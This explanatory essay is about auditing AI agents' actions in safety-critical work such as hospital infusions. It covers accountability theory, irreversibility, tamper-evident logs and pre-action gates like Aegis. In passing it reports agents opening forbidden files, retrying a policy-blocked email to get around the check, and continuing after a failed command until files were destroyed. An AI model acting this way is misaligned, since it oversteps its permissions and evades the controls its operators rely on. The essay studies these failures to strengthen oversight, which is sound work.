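# Auditing AI agents after they act: accountability in safety-critical work

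## What it means to audit an agent after it has acted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools or machines. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with tools, which are functions that let the model query a database, edit a file, send a message, pay a bill or operate equipment. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Auditing an agent after it has acted means reconstructing its actions from evidence, checking them against the rules in force, and tracing who or what was responsible for the outcome. The stakes are highest in safety-critical work, such as in hospitals, aircraft and power grids, where a mistake can injure people or damage essential systems.

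An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if nobody can undo them before harm occurs. An action record stores the inputs an agent received, the tool calls it made, the results that came back, the approvals people gave, and the time of each.

Agents need this kind of scrutiny more than chatbots do because their errors have different consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls a chatbot's error informational because the reader notices a wrong answer and discards it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. It calls an agent's error operational because the effects outlast the conversation, and one irreversible step early in a task limits the corrections possible at every later step. This contrast slightly understates the risk from chatbots, since people do act on bad advice without noticing that it is bad. Even then, a person decides whether to act on the advice,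 while an agent may act with nobody in that position.

In a hypothetical case, a clinician asks a hospital's agent to manage a patient's infusion, the slow delivery of a drug into a vein by a pump. The agent delegates the dose calculation to a second agent, which uses an outdated figure for the patient's weight and returns a dose that is too high. The pump delivers the overdose. The chain of parties runs from the clinician through the two agents to the pump. The other parties are the developers of the two agents, the supplier of the patient-record system that held the weight, the pump's manufacturer, and the hospital, which is the operator (the organisation that puts the agent to work, or "deployer" in EU law).

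### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by computer scientists at four American universities, distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often treat as the same thing. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make that determination possible. Auditing is the process of examining the evidence.

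Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether the agent stayed within policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think that with most deployed systems, the company could not answer these questions confidently. They argue that no system can be accountable without being auditable, and they divide auditability into five conditions, ranging from whether the record preserves each action to whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

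An older definition of accountability requires more than a determination. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) was writing about the institutions of the European Union. He thought the word had become a loose synonym for good government, and he proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever can call for the account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship counts as accountability when the actor is obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

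Scholars disagree about whether that last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot punish but still obtain redress for people, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. The consequences need only be possible, and they may come from a different body than the one that questioned the actor.

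Much of what is called accountability in AI does not meet this definition. If the hospital published the complete action record of the infusion, that would be transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition for accountability because it does not commit any particular forum to examining the record. If an auditor worked through the record alone and correctly identified the outdated weight, that would meet the definition in *Auditable Agents*, but it would not meet Bovens's until someone had to answer for the finding.

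The software itself also seems unlikely to qualify as the actor in Bovens's definition. An agent can generate text that looks like a justification, but it has no career, licence or money to lose. On this reading, the action record is evidence in an account that the hospital, a developer or perhaps the clinician has to give. This is an inference, since Bovens framed the definition for public officials and was not writing about AI.

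Two difficulties that Bovens describes in public bodies readily apply to AI agents. One is the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, have the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the group, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest and gives medical disciplinary tribunals as an example, but it requires the most detailed evidence. Holding the whole organisation to account avoids most of the work of gathering that evidence. Agents add more contributors. In the chain that Nian and colleagues describe, responsibility can run from a user to an agent, then to a skill (a packaged routine, often from a third party), a tool and an outside service, with a human approval somewhere along the way.

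The other difficulty is the problem of many eyes, in which a single actor answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. After an overdose, a hospital could face questions from a court, an inspectorate and the clinician's professional peers, and the three could reach different verdicts on the same facts.

### When an action counts as irreversible

Whether anyone can undo an action depends on when they try and what else has happened by then. A deleted file is recoverable only if there is a backup. Nobody can undo a drug dose once it has entered the body, though a clinician may be able to treat its effects.

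*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small laboratory in Singapore, sets three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have saved that state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can satisfy only the first requirement, so even a perfect record of an action may not be enough to reverse it.

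Experiments show that an agent's actions can become harder to undo as time passes, because other people may make changes in the meantime. In one set of 48 trials, researchers edited a file as an agent would and then tried to recover the original by three methods. When another person had since changed the file, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's work. A merge that used the saved copy could reverse the agent's edit and keep the other person's work if the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created in a database made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

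Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action *a* is reversible if it has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

A compensable action cannot be exactly undone, but a follow-up action can lead to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only compensation that is too burdensome. The paper's examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup. The paper also separates the state of the world from the agent's working context. An operator can always cut that context back to an earlier point, but this does not reverse what the agent has done to a patient. The paper derives from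 these definitions that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what the user wants, no improvement in planning can fully satisfy the user. The proof nearly restates the definitions, but it does show that the limit comes from the actions available to the agent, not from its intelligence.

Any figure for how often agents act irreversibly depends on how raters classify actions, and raters can disagree. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, because deleting the message does not make its readers forget it. Even a single written scheme is hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings of agent tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, 75 of his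 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API, using Claude, Anthropic's own model, to classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. Calls on the simplest tasks appeared to have human involvement 87% of the time,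 compared with 67% for complex tasks.

The 0.8% figure is hard to apply to safety-critical work for several reasons. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding jobs full of repeated file edits, which probably lowers the irreversible share. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could not distinguish live use from tests or join separate calls into complete tasks.

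That last gap matters because a low rate per call can still mean a high rate per task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-call tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Real calls are not independent, and irreversible ones presumably cluster in certain deployments, so the actual share of tasks with an irreversible action is unknown.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65%. This share does not measure irreversibility, because editing a file and transferring cryptocurrency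 both count as actions. Stein leaves the separation of actions by reversibility to future work. Downloads also record installations rather than use, and the calculation counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package.

The study shows agents gaining access to consequential functions. The number of published MCP servers (the packages that contain the tools) able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the payment tools handle cryptocurrency, and *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, describes cryptocurrency transactions as potentially irreversible. Stein also found servers for medication management, but medical tools typically processed images and did not authorise prescriptions. An agent controlling an infusion pump would go beyond that typical use, though public data would not include a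 hospital's private systems.

Counts of tools can also mislead readers about what agents do. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools in their registry, or 21%, in the most severe class. That is far above 0.8%, but the figures do not conflict, because the 21% describes what tools could do and the 0.8% describes what agents did, under different definitions. Zhai and colleagues try to estimate agents' actions from the tools available to them. They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse, and conclude that a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are costly or impossible to undo. With ρ at 0.6, a run of 50 steps would contain at least 20. But this follows only if the agent calls its riskier tools at least as often, on average, as its safe ones, and an agent may read a hundred records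 for every message it sends. Finding out how often agents act irreversibly in hospitals or power grids would require counting their actions there, which neither usage study did.

### What people disagree about

Auditing the infusion after the drug is in the patient can still matter, Bovens suggests, because people who expect to answer for their conduct tend to adjust it beforehand. With agents, that effect would have to work through the hospital and the developers, who can foresee an inquiry and have something to lose from it. Some people doubt that an audit can matter once the harm is done, and would put the effort into stopping the pump before it runs.

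People also dispute whether the record can be trusted, since the systems under examination may have produced it and a company with a stake in the verdict may have stored it. They disagree about whether it should be read by the hospital's own staff, a regulator, an outside auditor, or another AI system that can get through more of it than any person could. They also disagree about whether anything changes afterwards. Finding that the second agent used an old weight protects the next patient only if someone changes where that agent gets its weights.

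## The case for building a reliable record of every action

An agent's inputs and intermediate steps are lost when its run ends unless the software around it records them. An investigator can interview a surgeon after a surgical error, but asking a model to explain what it did only produces new text. A hospital therefore has to decide what to record before an overdose happens. People who agree with Nian and colleagues that no agent can be accountable unless it is auditable start from this problem.

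Nian and colleagues argue that audits will still be necessary even if models behave better, because many failures start outside the model, in tools, outside services, software updates, human approvals or the way several agents are combined. In the infusion example, the agent that calculated the dose could have followed its instructions perfectly and still returned the wrong figure, because the weight it received was out of date.

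A good outcome is no substitute for a record of an agent's actions, because an agent can complete a task without acting safely. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with HarnessAudit, a method for checking every step of a run. They tried ten configurations of the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and passes messages between agents, on 210 tasks from eight fields, including healthcare and finance. They gathered their evidence through channels that the agents could not manipulate. Task completion was a poor indicator of safe conduct, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer. An agent could return a correct answer after opening files it had no permission to read. The researchers had planted decoys and forbidden resources in the tasks, so the violation rates should not be taken as estimates for a hospital.

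The strength of the claim depends on what accountability means. Nian and colleagues define it by what an auditor can determine, so it requires evidence almost by definition. Under Bovens's definition, an inspectorate could still make the hospital answer for an overdose that left no usable record, and could hold the missing record against it. But the inspectorate would struggle to tell a miscalculated dose from a faulty pump or a clinician's typing error, so it could punish the hospital without knowing what the hospital should fix.

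### From flight recorders to the ethical black box

The model for such records comes from aviation. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. At first the recorders logged little more than the time, the position of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' control movements. Modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Cars, gas networks and electricity networks also have data loggers.

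In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford argued that robots and autonomous systems should have a device that continuously records their sensor data and internal status. They considered the device critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to establishing who was responsible. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be wrong to put a robot among people without one. In a 2021 Robohub post, *Back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box*, Winfield wrote that investigating robot accidents without such a device would be "more or less impossible".

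*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional inquiry to show what the recorder would add. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot, which should detect a fall and call for help, wanders around the flat instead. Investigators learn from the previous 24 hours of data in its black box that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub for the home's sensors, that its own camera and navigation data were faulty, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. No witness had mentioned any of this.

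The investigators still needed the witnesses. The cleaner told them that she routinely wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The black box had no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. An agent's own log has the same limit, since it can only include what reached the agent. The case is invented, so it illustrates how an inquiry might use a recorder but is not evidence that a recorder would succeed.

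Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, extended the proposal from robots to automated systems in general. The group included Winfield, Jirotka and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They wanted independent auditors to check that developers had assessed the risks in advance, that the system kept an audit trail while operating, and that it followed local rules. They expected the contents of the trail to differ by industry. Trading firms already record each trade, but may need to record more about how software contributed to the decision. Medical devices would need to log every keypress with its time, along with sensor data on the device's state. For the infusion, the log would include any rate change a nurse made on the pump's own keypad, which the agents might never learn about.

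By 2026, guidance on AI agents commonly called for a reliable record of every action. Regulators and standards bodies in several countries were asking for automatic, tamper-evident logs complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions.

It has been easier to agree that a recorder should exist than to agree on what it must contain. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. It also requires the name and contact details of a responsible person. But in the records of the robot's operation, every field about what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any of the robot's decisions or the reasons for them.

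The draft has two other weaknesses as a basis for audits. First, new records overwrite the oldest when the storage is full. Second, each record ends in a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately changed a record could compute a new checksum to match. Winfield and colleagues published the document as a first draft for comment, not as a finished standard.

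### The five conditions, applied to the infusion

Nian and colleagues decide what a record should contain by working backwards from what an audit has to deliver. They write a defensible verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each of the paper's five conditions supplies one term. Action recoverability supplies s, the action under audit, and lifecycle coverage supplies c, the context in which it happened. Policy checkability supplies ν, the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it. Responsibility attribution supplies r, the responsible component or chain of components, and evidence integrity supplies σ, whatever protects the supporting record from alteration. If any one is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

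The infusion example can show what this means in practice. Suppose that the patient weighs 60 kg but weighed 80 kg at an earlier admission. The clinician prescribes 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram per hour, so the correct rate is 6.0 mg per hour. Agent A is the hospital's agent, and Agent B calculates doses. Their record might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Who acted | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
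| e₁ | 10:02:05 | Clinician | Tells Agent A to start the infusion at 0.1 mg per kg per hour |
| e₂ | 10:02:07 | Agent A | Asks Agent B to calculate the rate, passing on the patient's number and the prescription |
| e₃ | 10:02:08 | Agent B | Asks the patient-record system for the patient's weight; the result is 80 kg |
| e₄ | 10:02:09 | Agent B | Returns a rate of 8.0 mg per hour to Agent A |
| e₅ | 10:02:50 | Clinician | Approves 8.0 mg per hour |
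| e₆ | 10:02:52 | Agent A | Tells the pump to run at 8.0 mg per hour; the pump confirms |

Action recoverability concerns whether the record preserves what happened. The paper measures it by action coverage rate and record fidelity. The coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of fields preserved, out of those needed to reconstruct an action, averaged over the recorded actions. If the six entries cover every relevant action, the coverage rate is 6/6, or 1. A bare list of tool names would also have a coverage rate of 1, but its fidelity would be close to zero because it wouldn't show details such as what rate the pump received.

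Lifecycle coverage also requires the record to preserve phases such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the record covers and the "gap burden", which is the total length of the missing phases. Both measures are necessary because a record that covers 90% of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

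Neither measure solves the more basic problem of how to interpret a missing entry, which Nian and colleagues leave open. The infusion record has no entry for a pharmacist's check, so an auditor cannot tell whether the check was skipped or was done but not recorded. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might help, because a missing entry would then suggest that the phase did not start or finish.

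Responsibility attribution means tracing an action from whoever carried it out back to whoever started it. The paper measures the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, and the average length of the chain recovered. Without e₂, Agent B would appear to have calculated a dose on its own initiative.

Even a complete chain can leave out the source of the mistake. The chain for the pump command runs from Agent A back to the clinician who gave the instruction. It omits Agent B and the patient-record system, where the wrong figure came from. For outcomes that several components produce together, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that shows which component's output influenced which action. The infusion requires such a network, which is harder to record than a chain because each agent has to note where its figures came from.

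### One missing field

Policy checkability means that the record contains enough information to decide whether someone broke a rule. Nian and colleagues limit it to structural rules, which a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. A check can find that the action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record has too little information to tell, which the paper writes as ⊥.

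Suppose the hospital has two rules. The first allows the pump to start only at a rate that a clinician has already approved. To check compliance, an auditor needs the approved rate, the commanded rate, the approver's role and the times of approval and start, all of which are in e₅ and e₆. A clinician approved 8.0 mg per hour at 10:02:50, and the pump started at that rate two seconds later. The action complied with the rule, although the patient was receiving a third more than the prescribed dose. The approval requirement did not protect the patient, since the record contains no evidence that the clinician saw the weight used to calculate the rate.

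Under the second rule, a dose calculation may use a weight only if it was measured within the past 24 hours. Checking this requires the date of the measurement. Entry e₃ includes the weight and the time of the query but not the measurement date, and a query made this morning can return a weight from years ago. No other entry has the date, so the result is ⊥.

Nian and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose that a rule π can be decided only if every field in a set F appears somewhere in the entries that could bear on the rule. If one of those fields is missing from all of these entries, then π(L) = ⊥ for the record L. They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that the number of events a system logs is a poor guide to which questions an auditor will be able to answer. The hospital could log the state of the pump every second and add thousands of entries without making its second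 rule any easier to check. If e₃ included the date of measurement, the auditor could decide the rule and would find a violation.

The gap would barely affect the paper's other measures. The infusion record still has a coverage rate of 1. If the weight query needs five fields and has four, while the other five entries are complete, fidelity is (5 + 4/5)/6, or about 0.97. If nobody listed the date as a necessary field, fidelity is 1. Only the share of rules that can be checked from the record, here one out of two, reveals the problem, and only if the hospital wrote the rule down before the audit.

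When the record cannot settle a question, an investigator may still find the answer elsewhere. The investigator could look up the date of the weight in the patient-record system, much as Rose's investigators interviewed the cleaner. But the investigator would then depend on a second system with its own owner, and somebody may have since overwritten the weight.

Recording the date would also have made the violation detectable sooner. The paper defines detection latency as the time between a violation and the earliest moment when it can be determined from the record. Agent B returned the rate 43 seconds before the pump started. If e₃ had included the date, a program that checked the rule as entries arrived could have raised the alarm within those 43 seconds, using the same record that an auditor would need later.

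The framework leaves some difficult decisions to its users. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of their measures meet thresholds chosen for each deployment, but they don't say how to choose them, so a hospital could set its own thresholds low. Many important rules are also not structural. No program can determine from the table whether 8.0 mg per hour was clinically appropriate for this patient, or whether the clinician should have noticed that it was too high.

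### Making later changes detectable

Everything so far assumes that nobody has changed the record, so Nian and colleagues consider evidence integrity the foundation for the other four conditions. They rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the record is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds their contents. Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

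A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which works like a fingerprint. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character of the input produces a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

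For the last three entries of the infusion record, this gives:

h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

h₅ = H(h₄, e₅)

h₆ = H(h₅, e₆)

Suppose that after the overdose, somebody changes e₄ so that Agent B appears to have returned 6.0 mg per hour. The clinician would then appear to have raised the rate. An auditor who recomputes the hash from h₃ and the altered e₄ will find that it does not match the stored h₄. If the culprit replaces h₄ as well, the stored h₅ no longer matches, because it was computed from the old h₄. Replacing h₅ creates a mismatch at h₆.

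Replacing h₆ too removes the last mismatch, so anyone who controls the whole file can recompute all three hashes and make the altered record as consistent as the original. A hash chain therefore reveals tampering only if the auditor has at least one hash that the culprit could not replace.

Digital signatures are one way to provide it. The logging system signs each hash, or each batch of entries, with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The culprit can still compute a new h₆ but cannot sign it without the private key. The protection therefore depends on who holds that key, which Level 3 on the paper's scale does not specify. If the hospital keeps the key on the same server as the log, an administrator with access to both can rewrite the record and sign the result.

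Storing the latest hash with an outsider, such as a regulator or a public timestamping service, protects the record against tampering, even by the person who holds the key. If the hospital sends h₆ to the outsider at 10:03, nobody can later alter the six entries and still get the same hash. The outsider does not need to see the entries, so the hospital does not have to share the patient's data.

An outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the record. If somebody removes e₅ and e₆, the shorter chain still ends in a properly signed h₄ and passes every check unless the auditor knows that h₆ once existed. Someone with the key can still rewrite anything that has happened since the hospital last sent a hash, so it matters how often the hospital sends them.

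None of this helps with what happened before an entry was written. If a nurse changes the rate on the keypad and the pump never reports it, the chain is intact but the keypress is missing. If Agent B uses 80 kg and logs 60 kg, the chain preserves the false figure. Adding protection after an accident does not help much either. Nian and colleagues note that a signature can only show whether the record has changed since it was signed, so earlier edits stay hidden.

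### What Nian and colleagues measured

Many companies already trace their agents with monitoring tools, but this may not be enough. Nian and colleagues compared earlier work on evaluating, monitoring and auditing AI systems, and found only two approaches with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records and none that met all five conditions. They judged each approach by what its publication explicitly specified or implemented, so a company with good internal records would not show up in the comparison.

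The evidence from real software comes from an archived scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, examines code and configuration files without running them. It produced 617 security findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tool misuse, in which a tool accepts input from the language model without checking it, so a manipulated model could run commands or leak data.

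The paper argues that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because records are hard to trust if an attacker can feed anything into a tool. But a project could have a serious security flaw and still keep a complete, signed log, or have no known flaws and record nothing. The scan did not count missing approval entries, untraceable handovers or unprotected logs. Nian and colleagues accept that the findings are only a proxy for auditability, though they also describe them as a lower bound on the problem.

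The findings are a lower bound only if most of them are real, and a second scan in the paper's appendix gives some reason for caution. A later version of the same tool produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and then automatically classed 615 of them, or 90%, as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is deliberately designed to trust its plugins, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. Still, the paper reports no similar sorting of the 617 findings, beyond placing 134 in the highest confidence tier. The six projects also come from research papers published between 2023 and 2025, so they may not represent the commercial agents that hospitals buy.

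The other main evidence comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It scans the arguments of each call for signs of risk and checks them against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In every case it writes a signed, hash-chained entry, which corresponds to level 3.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. On 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads, it raised six false alarms (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay.

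Of these results, the delay best supports the case for records, because it suggests that detailed, protected logging need not slow an agent down. The 48 blocked attacks are mainly evidence about prevention, and they are weak evidence of how Aegis would fare against an attacker. Even if the 48 were a random sample of all possible attacks, blocking all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The set was curated, so even that estimate does not hold, and an attacker who knew how Aegis worked could look for calls that it lets through. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, Aegis would also wrongly stop about one in every 100 harmless calls.

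Aegis records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. For the infusion, its log would show Agent A starting the pump at 8.0 mg per hour, but might not link that figure to Agent B's calculation. The auditor would then have to establish the connection by other means.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the largest gaps in their work. They built the tools behind all their main evidence and would welcome independent replication. They also have not taken any deployed system through a complete audit, from a known violation to a finished verdict. Their results therefore support the claim that parts of a good record are practical to build, but no one has tested whether having such a record helps auditors reach correct verdicts more often.

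In the meantime, they propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" for each agent system. The card has one question on each of the five conditions and a sixth on what happens when logs are missing. On the sample card for Aegis, the answer to the sixth is that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

### Cost and privacy

The 8.3 milliseconds cover only the delay that Aegis adds to each call. The paper gives no figures for storing the records, checking the chain or paying people to read them. This delay is negligible next to a language model's response time, but it would be long for an automated trading system that reacts in microseconds.

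Flight recorders save storage space by discarding old data. According to Winfield and colleagues, an aircraft recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. This works because people generally know at once when an aircraft or a car has crashed. But a dosing error may go unnoticed for days, until a patient's kidneys begin to fail, and by then such a recorder would have overwritten the relevant entries.

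A better way to save is to choose what to record. Falco and colleagues propose that each industry choose its data according to the risk of failure and the severity of the harm. Nian and colleagues suggest designing the record around the rules that an auditor will need to check. A hospital could list its rules, work out which fields each one requires, and log those in full while leaving out much of the rest. The risk is that an accident may result from something that no rule anticipated. For example, the designers of a log for Rose's robot would probably not have included a field for disinfectant.

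Privacy is the harder objection. The infusion record contains a patient's weight and prescription, and a hospital's agents would produce such records all day. Collected in one place, they would attract thieves and tempt curious staff. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with recording every action in full. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and storing hashes instead of the data. They treat privacy as a constraint on how to design the evidence, not a reason to do without it, but they admit they have not established which of these methods would leave a record detailed enough to audit.

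Hash chains make deletion awkward, since removing the weight from e₃ would make the chain look tampered with. The hospital could instead keep the weight in a separate file and put only the weight's hash in e₃, so that it could later delete the file without disturbing the chain. But a computer could recover the weight from a plain hash almost instantly by trying all of the roughly 1,700 possible weights between 30 and 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg. To prevent this, the hospital would have to combine the weight with a long random number before hashing it, keep that number in the same file, and delete the two together.

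After the deletion, the chain would still prove that nobody had altered the remaining entries. But an auditor could no longer check any rule that depended on the patient's weight, just as if the hospital had never recorded it. The hospital would therefore have to keep the file for as long as anyone might have reason to question the dose.

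## The case for stopping irreversible actions before they happen

In the infusion example, Agent A started the pump two seconds after the clinician approved the rate. An audit could later establish that Agent B had used an old weight for the patient, but it could not remove the drug from the patient's body. By contrast, if an agent wrongly charges a customer, an audit can lead to a refund. When harm can't be undone, an audit's findings can only help other people, so some people would rather put the effort into checks before the agent acts.

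Speed strengthens the case for prevention, because a fast agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone opens the log. Few advocates of prevention would give up records altogether. They and the advocates of auditing mostly disagree about which approach should get the next round of money and attention.

### What delay costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 irreversible actions an hour, day and night, and 0.5% of them are harmful. That is one harmful action an hour, or 168 a week. By the time of the first weekly audit, 168 harmful actions would have taken effect, compared with one by the first hourly audit. If a gate checked every action before it took effect and stopped 90% of the harmful ones, about 17 would get through each week.

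These figures are not directly comparable, because an audit prevents nothing until somebody acts on its findings. How much it then prevents depends on whether the errors share a cause.

| Measure | Harmful actions in a week if all the errors share one cause, which someone fixes at the first audit | Harmful actions in a week if the errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly audit | 168 | 168 |
| Hourly audit | 1 | 168 |
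| Gate that stops 90% | 17 | 17 |

If one faulty data field causes every error, the hourly audit does better than the gate. If each error has its own cause, fixing one does not prevent the next, and auditing more often does not reduce the total. The case for gates is therefore strongest when errors have unrelated causes, or when a single error would be a disaster.

Both measures have drawbacks that the table leaves out. One person reading all 200 actions every hour would have 18 seconds for each. At the 1.2% false alarm rate that Nian and colleagues measured for Aegis, a gate would stop about 400 harmless actions a week, along with about 151 harmful ones. In a hospital, wrongly blocking a drug can also injure a patient.

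### Choosing which actions to hold back

An operator can reduce these costs by sorting actions by reversibility and saving the strictest checks for the actions that need them. The four classes that Zhai and colleagues propose could serve as a policy. An agent could read data freely, take reversible actions by itself, and take compensable actions up to a set cost, but it would have to wait for a check before any irreversible action.

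Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances, however. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, retells a user's account of Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent. The user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. Moving a file can normally be undone exactly, so an operator who had classed the command as reversible would have let it run. Checking that the folder existed would have saved the files.

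Preparation can also make an action reversible. Vanlightly recommends methods that databases already use, such as logging each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and storing backups that nobody can overwrite. He suggests recovery may need to happen outside the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood a system's state may do more damage while trying to repair it.

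No backup helps once a drug is in the body, but the hospital could still divide the action into stages. Its agent could prepare the infusion, with a separate step to start the pump and time for a check in between. For actions that affect many people, an operator could begin with a small group and look at the results before continuing.

Limits on rate and size restrict the damage when other checks fail, but they catch only errors large enough to cross them. The correct rate for the patient was 6.0 mg per hour. A pump that refused any rate above 12 mg per hour would stop a tenfold error, but would accept the 8.0 mg per hour that Agent A requested. A per-kilogram limit would not help if the pump took the patient's weight from the same outdated record. A safety function therefore has to be independent of the agent's data as well as its decisions.

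### Advice for industrial control

Power stations, water works and factories run on operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can make up plausible but false information.

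The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. Operators should also decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control.

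The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI standing access to the network. In one example, an AI system reads equipment data and recommends when to do maintenance, but cannot change anything in the plant. Its mistakes can still mislead the engineers, but they have a chance to catch them before acting.

The guidance is voluntary engineering advice, and it doesn't measure how many accidents these controls prevent. CISA and its partners want operators to keep records as well as use these controls. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.

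### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

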